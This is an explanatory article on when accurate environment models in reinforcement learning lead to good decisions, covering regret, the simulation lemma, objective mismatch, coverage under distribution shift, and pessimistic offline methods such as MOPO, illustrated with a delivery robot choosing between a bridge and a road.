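# When accurate environment models lead to good decisions: distribution shift, adversarial inputs and regret guarantees

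## What counts as an accurate model, a good decision and a shift?

An environment model, or world model, is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to compare actions before taking one. The idea long predates these programs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recounts how, in 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds.

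Researchers now use the term "world model" for many kinds of system. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that produce future observations and actions together. A model used to choose between actions has to take the action as an input. As Zhu points out, a video predictor trained on footage with no record of the actions averages over whatever the people in the footage did. It therefore cannot compare the results of turning left and turning right.

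An agent with an accurate environment model can still make bad decisions. The model's predictions may be good on average but poor in the one situation that matters for the decision, or the environment may have changed since the model was trained. A small example can distinguish these cases.

### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot has to reach a customer on the far side of a river. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open. If it is closed, the trip takes 60, because the robot finds out only on arrival. The road always takes 20. If the bridge is closed with probability q, the bridge route takes 10(1 − q) + 60q = 10 + 50q minutes on average. That equals 20 when q is 0.2, so the bridge is the better choice when q is below 0.2 and the road is better when q is above it.

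Suppose the robot learned its model in a season when q was 0.1. It expects the bridge to take 15 minutes, so it correctly picks the bridge. On one trip in ten it will lose 40 minutes compared with the road, through bad luck rather than a bad decision. If q rises to 0.3 and the robot still picks the bridge, the trip takes 25 minutes on average, 5 more than the road. Regret is how much worse a decision or policy does than a stated benchmark. Here the benchmark is the better of the two routes at the true value of q, so the robot's regret is 5 minutes.

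Regret depends on the benchmark. A robot that knew each morning whether the bridge was open would average 10 + 10q minutes, or 11 when q is 0.1. Measured against that benchmark, the original robot has a regret of 4 minutes even in the season for which its choice was right. The benchmark also matters when q changes over time. Suppose q is 0.1 for 100 trips and then 0.3 for 50. Always crossing the bridge takes 2,750 minutes in expectation and always taking the road takes 3,000, so a robot that always crosses the bridge has no regret against the best fixed route. Against a robot that switches to the road when q changes and takes 2,500 minutes, it has a regret of 250. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this last quantity dynamic regret and recommends it for worlds that change, where there may be no single best policy to compare with.

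### States, policies and returns

The general vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and whether the bridge is open. In each state, the agent takes an action. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward is a number that scores each step. For the robot, it could be minus the number of minutes the step took. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly with some randomness.

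Often the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, which may be incomplete or noisy. The policy then has to base each action on the history of observations and past actions.

The return is the total reward that a policy collects, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still affect the agent's choices. *Reinforcement Learning* also interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step. With γ at 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the effective horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used γ = 0.997 for Dreamer 4, an agent that plays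 the video game Minecraft. Its effective horizon is about 333 steps, and a reward that far ahead still has about 37% of its full weight.

The horizon matters because small losses add up. If the robot makes repeated deliveries with γ = 0.99 per trip, its 5 minutes of regret per trip total 5 × 100 = 500 discounted minutes.

### How far a prediction is from the truth

A learned model replaces the true transition probabilities with estimates. Designers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the estimates that make the recorded transitions most probable. For the bridge, the estimated probability of closure is the number of closures divided by the number of crossings, so a log with 10 closures in 100 crossings gives 0.1.

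Theorists often compare the estimated distribution with the true one using total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. TV is half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. If a model puts the chance of closure at 0.1 and the true chance is 0.3, the sum is |0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.4, so the TV is 0.2. The sum is halved because one distribution's total excess on some outcomes equals its total shortfall on others, and the sum counts both. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

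TV also limits how far an average can move. Crossing times lie between 10 and 60 minutes, a range of 50, so a TV of 0.2 can change the expected time by at most 50 × 0.2 = 10 minutes. That is exactly the change from 15 to 25. The regret is only half of it, since the first 5 minutes merely use up the bridge's advantage over the road. (The simulation lemma extends this kind of bound to many steps in a row.)

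The bound limits the loss a given model error can cause, but a large error doesn't always cause a loss. If a robot estimates q at 0.01 when the true value is 0.19, it loses nothing, because the bridge is the better route at both values. If it estimates 0.19 when the true value is 0.21, the error is a ninth as large, but the robot takes the wrong route and loses time, though only half a minute.

A model can even predict perfectly and be useless for making decisions. Many current systems predict a compressed internal code, or latent representation, instead of raw images. Zhu considers an encoder that turns every input into the same constant, which makes the next code perfectly predictable but useless for choosing an action. A code with the same value for an open and a closed bridge would have this defect. Zhu therefore requires that an agent using only the code can do as well as one with the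 full history, a property called control sufficiency. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a milder form of the problem. Developers train models for predictive likelihood but judge them by the return of the resulting plan, so a model that uses its capacity on conspicuous but irrelevant detail can be worse for planning than a less accurate one.

### Searching with a model and training inside it

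Some agents use the model when they choose an action. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives the example of moving a cup, where the planner predicts the outcomes of candidate action sequences and selects the one that brings the cup closest to its target. Trying every sequence is impractical, because even two possible actions per step give over a million sequences of 20 steps. A common shortcut is the cross-entropy method, in which the planner samples sequences at random, scores the outcomes the model predicts for them, and shifts its sampling towards the best scorers, repeating the process several times. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a system for robotic manipulation, uses this method, carries out only the first part of the best plan, and then plans again from the latest observation. This replanning, known as model predictive control, allows the planner to use new observations to correct predictions that have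 drifted.

This method is harder to use on long tasks because the search grows and prediction errors accumulate. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. One generates intermediate situations that the agent could reach, and the other finds the actions that lead from each to the next. On navigation and manipulation tasks, planning with both models performed 135% better than planning with a single model.

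Good decisions depend on the quality of the search as well as the model. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, kept an existing model's representation and predictor and changed the planning around them. Mean success across four control domains rose from 77.5% with the cross-entropy method to 94.8%. Their system adds a learned starting proposal and a second check on whether the goal has been reached, so the gain is not due to better search alone. But it did not come from a more accurate predictor, since both conditions used the same one.

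The alternative is to train a policy inside the model. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next situation, and a reward predictor scores it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy. At deployment, the agent acts without any search. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 this way on a fixed set of recordings, and it became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *RISE* (2026) applies the approach to robots, and its policies beat strong alternatives on real tasks, including handling deformable objects and coordinating two arms.

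The survey *World Models* (2026) also distinguishes planning built into a policy during training from explicit optimisation at decision time. Systems can combine the two. In DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, a learned policy proposes moves and a search refines them. If someone corrects the delivery robot's estimate of q from 0.1 to 0.3, a robot that searches will take the road on its next trip, while one with a trained policy will keep crossing the bridge until someone retrains it.

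### Four threats to the robot's choice

Ordinary estimation error occurs even when deployment matches training exactly. Suppose the true q is 0.25, so the road is better. A log of 100 crossings has about a one in ten chance of containing fewer than 20 closures, and a robot that learned from such a log will choose the bridge, with a regret of 2.5 minutes relative to the road. With 1,000 crossings, the chance of a closure rate below 20% falls to less than one in a thousand. More data of the same kind fixes this error if the model is flexible enough to represent the true pattern.

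The remaining threats involve either an opponent or distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the one the agent meets in deployment. In policy-induced shift, the world stays the same, but the agent's new policy takes it into situations that the data collector rarely visited. For example, a cautious human driver records 1,000 trips, 990 by road and 10 by bridge. The driver finds the bridge closed on one of those 10 trips, so the model estimates the probability of closure, q, as 0.1, while the true value is 0.3. If the model predicts the road perfectly, its average TV error over the log is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which looks very accurate. But the robot relies on the estimate of 0.1 and takes the bridge on every trip, where the error is 0.2, a hundred times the average. The log lacks coverage, meaning that it does not represent well the situations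 the robot will meet and the actions it will take under its policy.

Builders of current systems report this problem. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn users of their robot simulator that "the cloth will look strange" if they push the arms where the training data never went. *RISE* lists the accuracy and coverage of its learned model as limits on the method. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits, which is why the recent robot-training system World-VLA-Loop feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the model.

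Environment shift is a change in the transition probabilities themselves. When repair work begins, q rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The model may have been exact for the old season, but the regret against the road is now 5 minutes, the same as under the cautious driver's log. More crossings from any date would have corrected that log, whereas after the repairs begin, old crossings support the wrong route no matter how many there are. Some changes leave no trace in the old data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. A planner who doesn't know what q will be next season may have to work with a range of values, called an uncertainty set.

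An adversary can do more harm than any fixed change in q. If a competitor closes the bridge whenever the robot heads for it, every crossing takes 60 minutes and the regret against the road is 40. No single closure probability describes this bridge, because its state depends on what the robot does. One branch of learning theory therefore drops the assumption that outcomes follow stable probabilities. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning* describes, an unknown adversary may choose the whole sequence of observations, and the agent tries to come as close as possible to what the best policy would have achieved.

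The adversary can also leave the bridge alone and change what the robot sees. A sign might show whether the bridge is open before the robot chooses a route. If the sign is always correct, the robot does as well as the rival that knew each morning's state, averaging 13 minutes when q is 0.3. If someone makes the sign read "open" when the bridge is closed, the robot takes 40 minutes longer than it would have by road. A false "closed" makes the trip 10 minutes longer than it would have been by the bridge. The false sign is an adversarial input, an observation chosen by someone who wants the agent to decide badly. The robot's transition model can still be perfectly accurate, with 60 minutes for a closed bridge and 10 for an open one, because the error enters before the model makes any prediction.

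## How much can small prediction errors cost when nothing shifts?

Even when deployment matches training exactly, a model trained on a finite log has slightly wrong probabilities. For a single trip, the total variation (TV) distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones limits the resulting loss. Longer tasks are harder to analyse because each prediction after the first starts from a predicted state, so errors can build up. The standard limit on the total loss is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, a paper on agents that explore efficiently.

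### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares what one fixed policy earns in the true environment with what it earns in the model. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the policy can expect from that state onwards. It can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Write V̂(s) for the value that the model predicts. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of any state, and ε_T the largest L1 error in the next-state probabilities of any state, so that the TV error is at most ε_T/2. Then in every state

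|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce a short proof. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The model can get the reward wrong, by at most ε_R. It can also assign the next-state probabilities wrongly. Values span a range of 1/(1 − γ), so a TV error of ε_T/2 moves their average by at most ε_T/(2(1 − γ)), which the discount then multiplies by γ. Finally, the model can be wrong about the value of the next state itself. If D is the largest value error in any state, this adds at most γD. Together,

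D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

If γ = 0.99 and a model has perfect rewards but an L1 error of 0.01 in its transition probabilities, one step of wrong probabilities lowers the return by at most 0.495. Over the effective horizon of 100 steps, that bound grows to 49.5, about half of the largest possible return. With an L1 error of 0.1, the bound is 495, which is useless because no policy can have a return above 100.

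### A bound that cannot be improved

Lobel and Parr traced this excess to how the proof adds up errors. At every step, it allows the model to misplace a new portion of probability, as if none were already misplaced. Counted this way, the L1 distance between the true and predicted distributions can grow by 0.01 per step. It would reach 2 after 200 steps, which means the distributions don't overlap at all, and 4 after 400 steps, which is impossible because the maximum is 2.

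They therefore tracked the overlap between the distributions, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus the TV. If the one-step distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2 at every step, the distributions after t steps overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. With an L1 error of 0.01 per step, the two distributions share at least about 37% of their probability after 200 steps.

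One can picture a real robot and a simulated one that set out together and stay together at each step with probability at least 0.995. While they are together, their rewards differ by at most ε_R. Once they part, the difference is at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives the new bound:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For γ = 0.99 and perfect rewards, the two bounds compare as follows.

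| L1 error per step | Original bound | Tight bound | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

For very small errors, the original bound is the linear approximation to the new one, so the two nearly agree in the first row.

A two-state example shows that the new bound is the lowest possible without further assumptions. In the true environment, each state always leads back to itself. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives none. The model's only error is a probability of ε_T/2 per step of moving from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of the first state is 100. With an L1 error of ε_T = 0.01, the model's value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 66.9, and the gap is exactly the 33.1 in the table. The discount can be read as a 1% chance per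 step that the interaction ends. The error adds about half a percentage point to that chance, which removes a third of the value over a long horizon.

Most models aren't wrong in such a damaging way. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) tested a related bound for deterministic environments on 525 small problems. The bound held in all of them, but for the median problem the error was 29 times smaller than the bound in one family and 286 times smaller in the other. But the worst case in each family came within about 0.1% of the bound. A designer who knows only the size of the model's errors can't rule out a case like that.

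### From a wrong value to a wrong decision

In the two-state example the agent has no choice to make, so a value error of 33.1 causes no regret. Suppose the roles are reversed, so that the model predicts a safe first state worth 100 while the real one leaks and is worth 66.9. Suppose also that the agent has an alternative with a reward of 0.9 per step, which the model correctly values at 90. The agent chooses the first state, and its regret is 23.1. If the alternative's reward were 0.6 per step, the same model error would cause no regret, because the alternative would be worth only 60 and the first state would still be the better choice.

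The regret can be larger when the model overrates one option and underrates another. Suppose the robot's model can be off by up to 3 minutes on each route. The bridge takes 25 minutes on average and the road 20, but the model predicts 22 for the bridge and 23 for the road. The robot chooses the bridge and loses 5 minutes. It could never lose more than 6, because if one route were more than 6 minutes faster, the model would still predict it to be faster.

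The same argument works for whole policies. Let B be the bound on the value error of any policy. The best policy's value in the model is at most B below its true value. The planner selects the policy with the highest value in the model, so the selected policy scores at least as high there as the best policy does. The selected policy's true value is at most B below its value in the model, so its regret against the best policy is at most 2B. With an L1 error of 0.01, 2B is 66.2 out of a possible 100. With an error of 0.1, 2B exceeds 100, so the bound doesn't rule out even the largest possible regret.

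The argument assumes that the planner finds the best policy in its model. It also requires the model to be accurate for both the truly best policy and the one that planning selects. Nobody knows either policy when collecting the data.

### Errors where the policy goes

One way to deal with this is to require a small error for every state and action, as the original lemma does. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that a small maximum error is hard to achieve and the maximum is hard even to measure. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the maximum with an average over the states and actions that the policy meets in the true environment, so errors elsewhere don't count. A small average error over the training log is enough only if the log represents those states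 and actions well, a condition called coverage.

This version comes from an exact equation. The error at each visited state is the next state's expected value under the model's probabilities minus its expected value under the true ones. The discounted sum of these errors is the total value error. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson gives the reverse version, which counts visits inside the model and uses the true values. In both equations, overestimates at some steps can cancel underestimates at others. A bound based on TV ignores this cancellation, which is one reason it is often far above the real error.

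Luo and colleagues describe the error's growth with the horizon as quadratic, because the coefficient contains 1/(1 − γ) twice. Jiang calls it linear, because one of those factors is the largest possible return. Both descriptions are correct. With an L1 error of 0.001, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the effective horizon from 100 to 200 steps and roughly quadruples the original bound, from 4.95 to 19.9. The largest possible return also doubles, from 100 to 200, so the bound only doubles as a share of that return, from about 5% to 10%.

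The same growth appears when the task has a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, where the original bound becomes ε_T·H(H − 1)/4. For an L1 error of 0.01, the bound is 0.225 out of 10 for a ten-step task and 24.75 out of 100 for a hundred-step task. Luo and colleagues say this growth is why some algorithms run their model forward for fewer than ten steps at a time.

The choice of units for reward can make the problem look much harder or easier. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scales rewards so that the total for a whole run lies between 0 and 1. It proves that if an agent then learns by maximum likelihood and plans with suitable optimism or pessimism, its regret against the best policy hardly depends on the horizon. This result covers only errors that arise from learning on data, while the lemma allows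 arbitrary errors.

### A low training loss can hide a bad model

The lemma requires a small TV error, which is hard to minimise directly. Designers can instead use maximum likelihood, which makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence small given enough data and realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the models the learner considers. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the model's. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the TV error is at most √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.00005 therefore guarantees a TV error of at most 0.005, equivalent to the L1 error of 0.01 used above. Because of the square root, halving this bound requires a KL divergence four times smaller.

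Many deep-learning systems instead predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. Jiang points out that this need not make the TV small. If a model places the robot a millimetre from where it ends up, the predicted and true states are different outcomes, so the TV is 1. An error of a millimetre rarely matters, but other small errors can. Suppose the state is a camera image of 10,000 pixels, and the barrier that closes the bridge covers ten of them. A model that leaves out the barrier gets 99.9% of the pixels right but misses a difference of 50 minutes.

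Squared error is a sound choice when values are smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. If the value changes by at most L for each unit of distance, a prediction that is off by a distance d changes the value by at most Ld. The barrier violates this condition unless L is enormous. Timor and colleagues' bound also relies on smoothness, and it loosens as the dynamics, rewards or policy become more sensitive to small changes. Jiang's argument requires smoothness of the values inside the learned model, which the designer can examine. Linear control problems with quadratic costs meet the condition, and when their noise is Gaussian, minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing likelihood.

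MuZero trains its model by comparing rewards, which its planner uses, rather than states. Training starts from a recorded state, replays the recorded actions inside the model and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. Jiang proved that in a random environment, a wrong model can get a lower loss under this method than the true one, even with unlimited data.

In a version of his counterexample adapted to the robot, a coin toss each morning determines which of two bridges is open, and a sign shows the robot the result before it chooses. The robot earns 1 for taking the open bridge and 0 for the closed one. The log comes from a robot that chose at random.

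The true model simulates each morning with an independent coin toss, so its simulated morning matches the recorded one only half the time. It predicts the right reward when they match and is wrong by 1 when they differ, so its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model replaces both kinds of morning with a third kind, on which either bridge gives a reward of 1/2. It is always wrong by 1/2, so its squared error is 1/4. Training therefore selects the wrong model. A robot that follows the sign actually gets a reward of 1 every morning, but the wrong model values that policy at 1/2.

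Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) identified the cause in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. The loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, so training favours models with too little randomness. In the bridge example, the real coin toss adds 1/4 to both models' losses, and the true model's own simulated toss adds another 1/4 to its loss. They correct this by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting the estimated variance. On simulated walking tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for a humanoid body but made less difference for a dog. They also recommend a separate, standard loss for learning state values, because the MuZero-style loss can distort these values even when the model is perfect.

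MuZero itself uses a deterministic model, which has no such variance. But reward prediction has another weakness that appears even in a deterministic environment. In Jiang's second example, an agent makes a series of left or right turns, and the reward is 1 if the last turn is left and 0 if it is right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for turning right every time. In a log of random 20-turn runs, that sequence appears about once in a million runs, so the loss almost never reveals the mistake. A planner using this model would turn right every time and earn nothing. Maximum likelihood would quickly rule the model out, because the model also predicts the wrong next state after every right turn, and right turns make up half of the log.

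### Training a model for its use

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, coined the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between training a model for likelihood and using it for control. In their experiments, models with higher likelihood did not always control better. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a model's accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen using it. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) extends the criticism to simulated people in robot training, which researchers usually judge by how closely they resemble real people, not by how much they help the robot learn.

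*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A model that ignores the screen predicts poorly what a camera would record, but it gives the correct value for every policy.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. They start from a chosen set of policies and a set of value functions, which assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state is the same under both, for every combination of policy and value function from these sets. Such a model can be much simpler than the true one. Grimm and colleagues also proved that when a model class is too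 limited to contain the true environment, maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model that the class does contain.

The freedom shrinks as the agent needs the model for more purposes. With ten states and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. If the model has to be right for both actions and five independent value functions, at most 100 remain free. With ten independent value functions, none remain free, and the model must match the true probabilities.

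The wrong model of the two bridges shows the danger of choosing too small a set. It correctly predicts a value of 1/2 for a robot that chooses at random, so it is value equivalent for that policy, but it is wrong about the policy of following the sign. An even weaker requirement is that the model get the value of the best policy right. Dann and colleagues reject this as a basis for choosing policies. If the road takes 20 minutes and the bridge 25, a model that swaps the two times gets the best time right but recommends the slower route.

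Operations researchers have developed a related approach, decision-focused learning, mainly for decisions that don't unfold over many steps. The usual method trains a predictor of the unknown costs to reduce its prediction error, then gives the predictions to an optimiser. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictor to reduce how much more the resulting decision costs than the best decision, with both measured under the true costs.

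A tutorial by Liu (2026), *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example similar to the robot's. One route has a fixed cost of 1, and the other's cost depends on a number x that summarises conditions such as the weather. The straight line that best fits the second route's cost puts the switch between routes at about x = 4, when it should be near x = 1. Another line fits much worse but puts the switch in the right place, so it leads to better decisions. This can happen because a straight line is too simple to fit all the data, so the training method determines where it is accurate.

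Liu reports that when the model class does contain the truth, decision-focused methods can learn more slowly than ordinary prediction. The decision loss keeps only the information that affects the choice. It is also hard to minimise, because a slight change in the predicted travel times usually leaves the route unchanged. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere and jumps where the decision switches. Gradient methods can't make progress where the loss is flat, so designers replace it with smoother substitutes. The true travel times may also be missing, since a robot that took the bridge has no record of how long the road would have taken that day.

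Accuracy and good decisions are still compatible. In Liu's setting, a perfect prediction always leads to a perfect decision. The method in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) starts with the ordinary prediction error, removes the components that don't affect the decision, and trains on the rest.

### Errors near a tie

Small prediction errors usually change a decision only when two options are nearly equal, so the wrong choice is only slightly worse. If the true chance of closure q is 0.205 and the model estimates 0.195, the robot wrongly takes the bridge instead of the road, but its regret is only 0.25 minutes.

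Averaging over many cases makes the benefit larger. A fleet might serve many bridges, with closure probabilities spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, and use a model that underestimates each probability by 0.01. The model picks the wrong route only for bridges with q between 0.20 and 0.21, or 5% of them. Regret averages 0.25 minutes for those bridges and 0.0125 minutes across all bridges. If the error doubles to 0.02, twice as many bridges are affected and the average regret for each doubles, so the fleet's average regret is four times as large.

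Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, proved that this quadratic rule holds for a broad class of one-off decisions with linear costs. When errors are small, the average regret above that of the best decision rule with the same information is proportional to the square of the error. The constant depends on how many cases lie near a tie and how much the competing decisions differ. In simulations with three differently shaped sets of options, the measured exponents were between 1.980 and 2.016. The rule weakened as errors grew. The proof also assumes that cases are spread smoothly. If every bridge in the fleet instead had a q of 0.205, an underestimate of 0.01 would misroute every robot.

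When one option is clearly better than the others, even a large prediction error can be harmless, and getting the colour of every passing boat wrong doesn't affect the robot's decisions. Liu therefore recommends collecting data where the decision is in doubt. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues applied a similar idea to a battery that buys and sells electricity. They had a fixed number of simulated price scenarios and used most of them where prices could change the plan. This reduced regret by 30.8% compared with spreading the scenarios evenly. For the delivery fleet, the most useful extra crossings are at bridges where q is close to 0.2.

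## What is lost when a plan leaves the training data?

A robot could settle most doubts about a bridge by crossing it more times, but it often has to plan from the log it already has. Offline reinforcement learning is learning a policy from a fixed log, with no further trials. It is most useful where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in health care. The main obstacle is policy-induced shift, because the new policy may rely on actions that rarely appear in the log.

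### How much error a log can hide

Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient C, the largest value of d(s, a)/ρ(s, a) over all pairs of a state s and an action a. Here d(s, a) is the share of the new policy's steps on which it takes action a in state s, and ρ(s, a) is the share of the log's records that contain the same pair. In the cautious driver's log, 10 of 1,000 trips use the bridge, so ρ is 0.01 for that choice. A robot that always crosses the bridge has d = 1, so C is 100.

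Let e(s, a) be the model's error for each pair. Its average over the log is Σ ρ(s, a)e(s, a), and its average over the new policy's steps is Σ d(s, a)e(s, a). Since d is at most Cρ for every pair,

Σ d(s, a)e(s, a) ≤ C Σ ρ(s, a)e(s, a).

The average error can therefore grow by at most a factor of C. The error reaches this limit in the driver's example, where the model's error on the bridge was exactly 100 times its average over the log.

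Suppose instead that one pair appears in 1 in 1,000 training records but at every step of the new plan, so C is 1,000. If the model has a TV error of 1 for this pair and is perfect everywhere else, its average error over the log is only 0.001. But its error is 1 at every step of the plan, so the simulation lemma puts no useful limit on the loss. Testing on held-out records may not reveal the problem, because a sample of 500 from the same log has a 61% chance of not containing the pair. If the pair never appears in the log, C is infinite and the average error gives no information about the model's error on that pair.

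C describes the worst case. If the model's error is 0.001 for every pair, its average error stays at 0.001 when the policy changes, however large C is. But a designer who knows only the average error can't tell this model from the one with a single large error.

Many older guarantees for offline learning assumed a limit on C for every possible policy, a condition known as full coverage. This condition is very hard to meet in long tasks. In the earlier example of 20 left or right turns, a random log contains any particular sequence about once in a million runs. If the state records all the turns so far, C is therefore about a million for the policy of always turning right. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, point out that finding a data-collection policy that explores widely enough is extremely hard in large problems.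 They require only partial coverage, which means a limit on C for one good policy.

C can also overstate the problem because it doesn't account for the model's assumptions. If the log contains only northbound crossings and the robot plans a southbound one, C is infinite. But if every candidate model gives the bridge the same closure probability in both directions, the northbound crossings are enough to estimate it. Uehara and Sun therefore define a second coefficient. For each candidate model, they divide its average squared TV error under the new policy by its average over the log, and take the largest result. This coefficient never exceeds C and can be much smaller. It relies on realizability, the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. If southbound traffic faces more closures, that assumption is false, and the robot's estimate from the northbound log will be too low for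 its southbound crossing.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

A planner that maximises predicted return needs a model that is accurate for both the best policy and the policy it selects. Pessimism removes the second requirement. The designer estimates the model's uncertainty at each state and action, subtracts a penalty for that uncertainty from the predicted reward, and plans as usual.

The cautious driver's log contains one closure in 10 crossings, so the robot estimates the closure probability q as 0.1. But if q were 0.39, a log of 10 crossings would contain at most one closure about 5% of the time. If the robot takes 0.39 as the upper limit for q, the TV error is at most 0.29. Crossing times span 50 minutes, so the penalty is 50 × 0.29 = 14.5 minutes, which raises the bridge's predicted time from 15 minutes to 29.5. The robot therefore takes the road, which saves it 5 minutes per trip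 because q is really 0.3.

If q had really been 0.1, the same caution would have added 5 minutes to each trip. More data reduces this delay. With 100 closures in 1,000 crossings, the upper limit falls to about 0.12 and the penalised time to about 16 minutes, so the robot crosses the bridge.

A short argument shows why pessimism needs coverage only of a good policy. Let V(π) be the true return of a policy π, and let L(π) be an estimate that is never above it. The planner selects the policy π̂ with the highest L. For any other policy π*,

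V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*),

so the regret against π* is at most V(π*) − L(π*). This limit depends only on how far the estimate undervalues π*. The model can be badly wrong about other policies, provided that L stays below their true returns. In the robot's case, the log describes the road almost perfectly, so a pessimistic robot has almost no regret against always taking the road. Against the bridge, its regret could be as high as 14.5 minutes if q were 0.1, although the actual figure is 5.

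Two groups turned this idea into practical algorithms in 2020. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) starts from a bound u(s, a) on the model's error for each state-action pair and replaces the reward r with r − λu. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u bounds the TV error, λ can be γ/(1 − γ), the most discounted future reward the agent could lose by reaching a different next state than the model predicted. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, λ is 99. With this penalty, a policy's return in the model never exceeds its true return.

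For any policy π, let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along π's path in the model. Yu and colleagues proved that the policy they select has a true return of at least V(π) − 2λU(π). The factor of two arises because π's return in the model may be lower than its true return by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). If a good policy has an uncertainty of 0.0001 at every step, U is 0.01 and the regret against that policy is at most 1.98 out of a possible 100. With an uncertainty of 0.001 per step, the limit is 19.8.

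*MOReL* (2020) uses a sharp cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones, and any unknown pair ends the run by sending the simulated agent into a permanent "halt" state with a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues suggest that their gradual penalty may have an advantage, because it lets an agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

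Their theorem requires u to be a true upper bound on the error, and nobody has such a bound for a neural network. In practice, MOPO trains an ensemble, several separate networks that each predict a range of possible next states. For u, it uses the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts, and the designer chooses λ by hand. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

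MOPO was tested on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated walking and running robots in which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On the three datasets recorded while a policy was still improving, MOPO scored 53.1, 67.5 and 39.0, while the algorithm it builds on, which has no penalty, scored 47.3, 49.8 and 22.2. MOPO did worse on datasets with little variety. On the walking robot's "medium" dataset, it scored 17.8, while a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.3. On one dataset that included expert runs, MOPO scored 23.7, while imitating the recorded behaviour scored 111.9.

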